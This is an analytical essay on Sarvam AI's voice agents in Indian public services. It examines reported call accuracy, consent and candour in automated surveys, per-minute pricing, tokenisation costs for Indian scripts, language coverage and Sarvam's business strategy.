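Human callers may be the hardest standard for an automated agent to meet. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) compared human interviewers with robocalls, which play recorded questions, in a survey of 12,017 people in rural Pakistan. The completion rate for robocalls was 91 per cent lower, partly because people mistrusted automated calls. An agent that can hold a conversation may well do better than a robocall, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that gap it closes in India.

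### Accuracy in live calls

The Piramal Foundation used Sarvam's agents to teach village officials in Bihar and Jharkhand about welfare schemes and policy changes. In the first phase, the agent's accuracy on policy was about 48 to 55 per cent. If accuracy means the share of answers that were right, about half the answers officials heard in that phase were wrong. The team then revised the knowledge base from which the agent draws its answers, and accuracy rose above 95 per cent.

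The calls give some support to Kumar's view that models improve through deployment. The team found a serious fault and largely fixed it within weeks. It also learned that the average call lengthened from 47 seconds to 215 when the agent established the official's role, which would have been hard to discover in an office. But a few people who knew the schemes could have found the faults in the knowledge base without live calls, by asking the agent several hundred questions beforehand and seeing it fail half of them. The partners do not report how many officials received first-phase calls, or whether anybody called them again with the right answers, which matters because an official who has learned a wrong rule may repeat it to a whole village.

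Even the 95 per cent figure is uncertain. In the same case study, the partners write that accuracy rose to 80 per cent when the agent identified the official's role, and they do not explain how the two figures fit together. They also do not say who graded the answers, whether the graders were people or another language model, or how many answers the graders checked. They give no error rates by language and no account of harm from wrong answers. If each of the campaign's 1.1 lakh interactions contained one policy question, 95 per cent accuracy would still mean 5,500 wrong answers.

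An outside team could measure this by drawing a random sample of recordings in each language. Native speakers would write down what the citizen asked and what the agent replied, then compare the reply with the rule in force that day. For calls that fill in a record, they would compare the record with what the citizen said. Two people should grade each call, because a score is unreliable if graders often disagree on it. The team should count mistakes that could make someone lose a benefit separately from awkward wording.

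Checking the final record matters because small mistakes add up over a call. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a voice agent that enrols mothers in a health programme, and reports tests of its parts on 960 simulated calls in Hindi. The speech recognisers tested included Sarvam's Saaras v3. The median language model working from Saaras transcripts handled 94.5 per cent of individual answers correctly, but got only 90.7 per cent of the form's fields right by the end of the call. Of the rival recognisers, Scribe v2 did slightly better and Nova-3 clearly worse. These results concern Sarvam's recogniser inside somebody else's system. The speakers read scripted answers, whereas real callers hesitate and correct themselves, so live calls could easily go worse.

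AI4Bharat has already released code that could do part of this work. Josh Talks (2026) uses it to score a speech recognition test it built from unscripted phone conversations recorded across India. Linguists list the acceptable spellings in advance, so a recogniser isn't penalised for writing a name in a different script. AI4Bharat could run the same kind of check on a sample of Listen at Scale calls and publish the errors for each language.

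The reported figures also contain errors. The share of parents reached by SwaTaleem, a charity that phoned them about online fraud, is given as 93 per cent on one page and 61 per cent on another. The results of Karnataka's maize campaign include 5,100 farmers who "confirmed seed receipt", a figure that belongs to Odisha's seed scheme. Odisha's list of challenges mentions call centres overwhelmed on Budget Day, which also seems misplaced. The NHA connected with 12 lakh people according to the summary, but 14 lakh according to a later passage. Piramal's calls reportedly covered 141 districts in Bihar and Jharkhand, which have 62 between them. Most of these errors look like careless copying, and they are not evidence that anyone invented results. But outsiders cannot check most of the other numbers, so the errors are a reason to treat those numbers with caution.

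Sarvam published even less about accuracy after an earlier pilot for the Ministry of Agriculture. In October 2025 its agents called over 4 lakh farmers in four states to verify crop records, according to Sarvam AI's *Digital Crop Survey*. Sarvam considers the pilot a success but does not give the share of crops that the agent recorded correctly. The ministry's next target was up to 8 crore farmers, two hundred times as many. As a sensible safeguard, the ministry would send inspectors to places where the calls and the official records disagree.

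### Consent and candour

The partners say several campaigns asked people for consent, but they do not report how many refused. Gram Vaani, which ran a phone service for private health questions, had a 93.4 per cent engagement rate "after consent", which excludes everyone who refused. Gallup warns that obtaining consent through an AI interviewer may be illegal in the United States, so a human might have to begin the call.

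Consent was probably hardest to get right in the disability campaign. The agent asked about a sensitive subject, sometimes through a guardian, and sent the answers to ONEST in a form the partners describe as ready for "NGOs, schemes, and employers". A woman who agrees to talk about government help may not realise that an employer could learn about her disability. Explaining this properly takes time. She should also have a simple way to withdraw her profile.

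People may be franker with a machine than with a person. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites long-standing research in which respondents gave less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer was involved. Gram Vaani's service, which covers sexual health, may benefit from this. Its users started about a fifth of the conversations. But people may also be more likely to break off an automated interview. The same paper cites a study from 2000 in which 24 per cent did so, against 2 per cent with a human interviewer.

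When the government calls, people may hide the truth out of fear as well as embarrassment. Maharashtra's agent verified people's identity and also asked about unofficial payments. Someone who will need another certificate from the same office has a good reason to deny paying a bribe. The partners' figure for inefficiency and interference by middlemen, 2.75 per cent of interactions, is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the average service rating of 4.37 out of 5 is probably too high. In Uttar Pradesh, a family might fear that an honest answer about a son who has moved away would reduce its ration. Some people do report problems, though. In calls to 47,000 students about their internships, the charity Lend A Hand India identified 441 safety concerns.

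A trial in Kenya may clarify how far people trust such calls. In *Validating AI Voice Agent Methodologies for Behavioral Data Collection in Kenya*, Koca plans to randomly assign 800 people to a human or an AI caller and ask them about vaccines. The team will test for answers given to please the interviewer, and outside reviewers will read transcripts without knowing whether the caller was human or AI. Koca's team supplies the AI agents and does not appear to have published results yet. Maharashtra could run a similar test by having an independent body make half the calls without asking for names, then comparing how many people in each half mention a bribe.

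## What the figures on price and language coverage show

When Pratyush Kumar predicted in September 2026 that India would adopt AI at prices a billion users could afford, he also said Sarvam had handled 350 million minutes of voice AI in 12 months and was serving 400 million API calls a day, Business Standard reported. An API call is an automated request from one program to another. The number of calls is a poor guide to how many people use Sarvam, because one phone conversation can produce dozens of them. Recognising speech, composing a reply and speaking it may each take a separate request every time the caller talks.

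Minutes are a better guide. Shared among 1.4 billion people, 350 million minutes a year would be 15 seconds each. The total is plausible. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam's speech models transcribe over 500,000 hours of audio a month, which is over 360 million minutes a year. However, both numbers come from Sarvam, and the transcripts probably include recordings other than phone calls.

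Sarvam's other counts are harder to reconcile. In July it reported 10 million API calls a day, and about six weeks later Kumar reported 40 times as many. Either use grew very quickly or the company began counting something else. Sarvam also reported over two million conversations a day in July, which would add more than 150 million in three months. But its running total rose only from over 325 million in August (Sarvam AI's *Voice Agents*) to over 350 million in November (Sarvam AI's *Voice agents that sound human and deliver results*). The November total is also the number Kumar gave for minutes, so someone may have mixed up the units.

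### The price of a call

Sarvam's voice agents cost from ₹1 a minute when they went on sale in August 2024, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam Launches Revolutionary Full-Stack Generative AI Platform for India* (2024). Sarvam AI's *Voice Agents overview* now lists them from ₹3, so the starting price has tripled during what Kumar calls a deflationary period for AI. However, today's agents use newer models and can talk for up to an hour, and the ₹1 price may have been meant to attract the first customers. Sarvam does not specify whether the ₹3 includes telephone charges, and Sarvam AI's *Rent from Sarvam* lists a separate charge for phone numbers. The ₹3 price still looks cheap beside that of Bolna, a rival that charges about ₹5.52 a minute, or ₹4.15 for larger purchases, before phone and platform fees.

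Sarvam also sells the parts of a voice agent separately, which allows a rough estimate of what a minute costs to run. The prices are in Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*:

- Speech recognition costs ₹0.49 a minute.
- An agent that talks for half of each minute speaks roughly 400 characters. That costs ₹0.40 with Sarvam's cheaper voice model and ₹1.20 with the dearer one.
- The language model charges by the token, a fragment of text that may be a whole word or part of one. If the agent replies four times a minute and rereads 3,000 tokens of instructions and conversation each time, the 12,000 tokens cost ₹0.12. The replies themselves add less than a paisa.

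The total is between ₹1 and ₹1.80 a minute, nearly all of it for speech recognition and speech synthesis. The rest of the ₹3 would have to cover the platform, Sarvam's profit and perhaps the phone line.

If the government made one five-minute call a year to each of 1.4 billion people, the calls would total 7 billion minutes, 20 times the volume Kumar reported. They would have cost ₹700 crore at the 2024 price and would cost ₹2,100 crore today, or ₹15 a person. A buyer that large would surely get a discount, and Sarvam's accounts suggest that existing customers may already get one. At ₹3 a minute, the 350 million minutes Kumar reported would bring in ₹105 crore, but Dhruvaraj puts the company's revenue from all its products at ₹45.1 crore in the year to March 2026. This is weak evidence, because the two figures cover periods that overlap by only about half a year.

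The cost of a result matters more to a department than the cost of a minute. In the Listen at Scale calls, the disability campaign used 2.8 lakh minutes to complete 51,000 profiles, which is about ₹16 a profile at ₹3 a minute. A field worker who completed 15 profiles a day would have to cost less than ₹250 a day to match that. The health insurance campaign would have cost about ₹32 lakh. Each extra enrolment cost about ₹140 if the campaign caused all 22,000 of them, or about ₹1,400 if it caused only a tenth. Either price is probably worth paying to give a person over 70 free health cover.

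Kumar's claim about affordability is therefore believable for simple calls, if "affordable" means affordable to the state. The price list leaves out some of what a good service needs, such as officials to keep the answers up to date and people to take over when the agent can't handle a call.

### Public money and cheap training

According to PIB, the government selected Sarvam under the IndiaAI Mission as one of 12 organisations to build Indian models, with support worth ₹246.72 crore in money and computing power. That is $27 million at about ₹92 to the dollar, about the same as Vivek Raghavan's total figure of $25–30 million for the models.

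The public may have paid for nearly all the training, or private investors may have spent a similar amount on top. PIB does not separate money from computing power, report how much of the support Sarvam had used by February 2026, or explain how the government valued the computing power. If the government used the concessional rate, the same work would have cost more on the open market. In every case the sum is small, but its share of the total is consistent with Raghavan's admission that Sarvam needed the state's help.

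A single speech model can cost far less. Sarvam trained its audio model on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for five days, according to Dataquest's *Sarvam AI launches audio model for 22 Indian languages*. Those roughly 123,000 chip-hours would cost under $400,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and training recordings, which are often the hard part in India. In Swissnex's *Language AI Helps Include People Across Digital, Language and Literacy Divides*, Amitabh Nag, who heads the government's language platform Bhashini, described a "brute force" approach in which his organisation sent people into the field to find speakers, record them and transcribe what they said.

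In 2024 Sarvam argued that India needed small, efficient models. But Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that in July 2026 Kumar announced a model with more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and expected it within six months. Sarvam raised about $309 million in its latest funding round and wants to expand from about 2,000 advanced Nvidia chips to 10,000, according to Dhruvaraj. The argument from cheap training applies much better to the models Sarvam launched in February than to the one it is building now.

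### Model prices and Indian scripts

Some of Sarvam's prices have fallen, as Kumar predicted. The company cut the price of reading a page from ₹1.50 to ₹0.50 and credited more efficient systems, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI slashes Vision API pricing*. The price of speech recognition has barely changed from the ₹30 an hour listed in Sarvam AI's earlier *API pricing*, which also listed the company's language models as free.

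The language model prices have fluctuated since. In July Sarvam set the price of its 105-billion-parameter model at $0.80 (about ₹74) per million tokens, averaged over input and output. The company compared this with $4.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and $9 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kanchwala does not report whether the rivals' prices were also averaged over input and output, which affects the comparison because output usually costs several times as much as input.

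By November an upgraded version cost ₹25 per million output tokens and reportedly performed about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Kanchwala in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Input costs ₹10, and both prices are introductory, lasting until the end of 2026. Another version of Sarvam AI's *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* lists ₹15 for input and ₹60 for output. At ₹60, Sarvam's output would cost more than output from two Chinese models it also sells, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (₹55) and GLM-5.3 Flash (₹45). A department planning a five-year service should not assume that the ₹25 price will last.

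Prices per token can also mislead because models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. A typical model's token list starts with bytes, the basic units of computer storage, and adds longer fragments that were common in some sample of text. If the sample was mostly English, "book" becomes one token, while an Indian word may stay in many pieces. The Tamil word for book, *puttakam*, takes 24 bytes in Tamil script under the usual encoding, compared with four for "book". In the worst case it becomes 24 tokens, but a token list built with plenty of Tamil could reduce it to one or two.

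Tamil is harder still because its words change form. In *AI models for India*, Ravindran and Narayanan give the example of "book", which takes a different form when it is the object of a sentence or the owner of something. They argue that good rules for splitting text can greatly reduce the cost of training and the time a model takes to answer.

Suppose one model needs 100 tokens for a reply in Tamil and another needs 300. The second model's price per token must be a third of the first's for the reply to cost the same. Models produce tokens one after another, so at 100 tokens a second the full reply would also take three seconds instead of one, a delay callers notice. In the estimate above, however, tripling the language model's tokens would add only about ₹0.24 to the cost of a minute. For phone calls, encoding Indian scripts in fewer tokens probably matters more for speed than for cost.

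### Which languages a caller can use

Sarvam's language counts depend on the function. The figures below for February 2026 come from PIB, and the others come from Sarvam AI.

| Function | Languages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 22 | February 2026 |
| Speech recognition | 12 | November 2026 |
| Speech output | 11 | February and November 2026 |
| Translation | 23 | November 2026 |
| Document reading | 22 or more | February 2026 |
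| Voice agents | 10 | August 2024 |
| Voice agents | 11, plus English | late 2026 |
| UIDAI's system | 10, including English | February 2026 |

The drop in speech recognition from 22 languages to 12 may reflect a stricter standard, because Sarvam describes the 12 as "high-accuracy", and a model can accept speech in a language without transcribing it well. The company also sometimes counts English as an Indian language, so a difference of one between two lists may come only from whether English was included.

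A voice agent can serve a language only if every stage of the call works in it, including understanding the caller and speaking the reply. This is why Sarvam's agents work in 11 Indian languages even though the company translates among 23. The agents lack half of the 22 scheduled languages listed in India's constitution: Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Nepali, Sanskrit, Santali, Sindhi and Urdu.

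Coverage looks better when measured by people. The 11 supported languages were the mother tongues of about 89 per cent of Indians in the 2011 census. The remaining 11 per cent would be about 15 crore people today, many of whom know a second language. Urdu is the largest missing language, with about 5 crore speakers, many of whom could manage with the Hindi agent because everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close. However, the census counts Bhojpuri and dozens of other mother tongues as Hindi. Bhojpuri also had about 5 crore speakers, and a villager in Bihar who speaks it may struggle with the Hindi agent.

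A company has little commercial reason to go further. Collecting recordings in Bodo may cost as much as collecting them in Marathi, but Bodo has far fewer speakers to pay for the work. Bhashini plans for all 22 languages because it is a public body. Nag defends early release much as Kumar does, arguing that anyone who waits to perfect a system for 1.4 billion people "will never reach there". But Swissnex also quotes Nag as saying Bhashini began with narrow uses, a condition that Kumar usually leaves out.

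Not every gap in language coverage is due to technology. Sarvam's commercial agents have supported Bengali since August 2024, so UIDAI could presumably have had it too if the agency had wanted it enough.

### How well the languages work

Mistakes at one stage of a call can cause mistakes at the next. If the agent recognises 90 per cent of questions correctly and answers 95 per cent of those correctly, the caller gets a right answer about 86 per cent of the time. Information from one stage can sometimes correct a mistake at another. In an example published by Sarvam AI, its speech recogniser first transcribed a reply as "We are using it in the mushroom". When given the context that the agent had just asked which room, it transcribed the last word as "washroom". Such context helps less with names or account numbers.

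The scores that Kumar has cited concern reading documents. At the NDTV summit in February 2026, he gave results from what NDTV called internal benchmarks, which means that Sarvam ran the tests:

- On olmOCR Bench, Sarvam's Vision model scored about 84.3 per cent, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 80.2 and a ChatGPT model at about 70.
- On OmniDocBench, it scored 93.28 per cent.
- In a test of word accuracy, it scored 87.36 per cent against 82.51 for Gemini 3 Pro.

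OmniDocBench and olmOCR Bench are public tests, so others can repeat them, but they are poor evidence about Indian languages. OmniDocBench covers English and Chinese, and the documents in olmOCR Bench are mostly English. The test of word accuracy may use Indian scripts, since NDTV credits Sarvam with a lead in reading them, but NDTV does not name the languages or describe the documents. A score of 87.36 per cent still means about 25 wrong words on a page of 200. That is good enough for searching an archive, but somebody would need to check any names and plot numbers copied from a land record.

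Speech recognition is more important for a helpline, and researchers usually measure it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. An average rate can hide much higher rates for some callers. Suppose a test has 900 calls in Hindi with an error rate of 8 per cent and 100 calls of equal length in Santali with an error rate of 40 per cent. The overall rate is about 11 per cent, which looks respectable, but the service is almost useless to Santali speakers. The same can happen with dialects of one language, or with calls on a bad line.

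The *FormBharo* trial covered only Hindi, so it can't show how well the technology works in the other languages. The Josh Talks test is closer to what a department needs, provided it gives separate results for each language and dialect.

Sarvam has already promised work of this kind. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sarvam was one of 13 developers that signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026. The signatories agreed to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems. Sarvam could meet much of this commitment by publishing its error rates over ordinary phone lines in every language it offers, along with usage figures in the same units each month.

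### Can one company do all of this?

Doubts about Sarvam's breadth go back to its first products. In 2024 Raghavan said that most AI companies build models, adapt them or write applications on top of them, and that Sarvam wanted to do all three. Inc42 warned that Sarvam would face strong competition from other Indian start-ups and the makers of large models.

Vasu Eda makes a broader objection in ThePrint's *Why aren’t Reliance, Tata, Infosys using Sarvam yet?* (2026). Eda argues that Sarvam is trying to be a leading research laboratory, a provider of public infrastructure and a commercial start-up, and that no organisation has successfully combined all three. Public infrastructure has to put reliability first, while a start-up has to pursue sales. Eda also disputes the comparison with Aadhaar and UPI, because banks had to connect to UPI and beneficiaries had to enrol in Aadhaar, but nobody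 has to use Sarvam.

Eda is too harsh about customers. Eda asks in the column what Tata runs on Sarvam, but Tata Capital's chief digital officer appears on Sarvam AI's home page praising its voice agents for consumer loans. SBI Life Insurance is also introducing them for 8 crore customers, according to Dhruvaraj. The point about conflicting aims is stronger. Kumar wants the trillion-parameter model to compete in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research, none of which will improve a helpline's understanding of Maithili. The engineers and chips that Sarvam devotes to that model are unavailable for work on the missing languages.

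Sarvam's rivals also reach far more people. Dhruvaraj cites estimates by the data firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 33 crore monthly users in India by May 2026, nearly a quarter of the population, and that Gemini had 22.9 crore. Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT between April and June, two and a half times Sarvam's revenue for the whole previous year. These users have smartphones, and many can type, so they are not the villagers Kumar most often talks about. But if larger companies want to reach those villagers too, they can afford to collect speech in the same 11 languages, which are the obvious ones to start with.

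Sarvam responds that its product includes more than the languages. It trains its models in India, runs them on Indian servers and sends engineers to work with customers. Sarvam argues that hosting every model in a voice agent itself keeps data in the country, makes replies faster and prevents outside suppliers from interrupting the service. Business Standard reported in November that Raghavan also argued for technology designed around Indian languages and speech.

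This is a good reply for a customer like UIDAI, which wants the whole system on its own premises and someone to call when it breaks. It is less convincing for an ordinary state helpline, which another Indian firm could build from openly available models.
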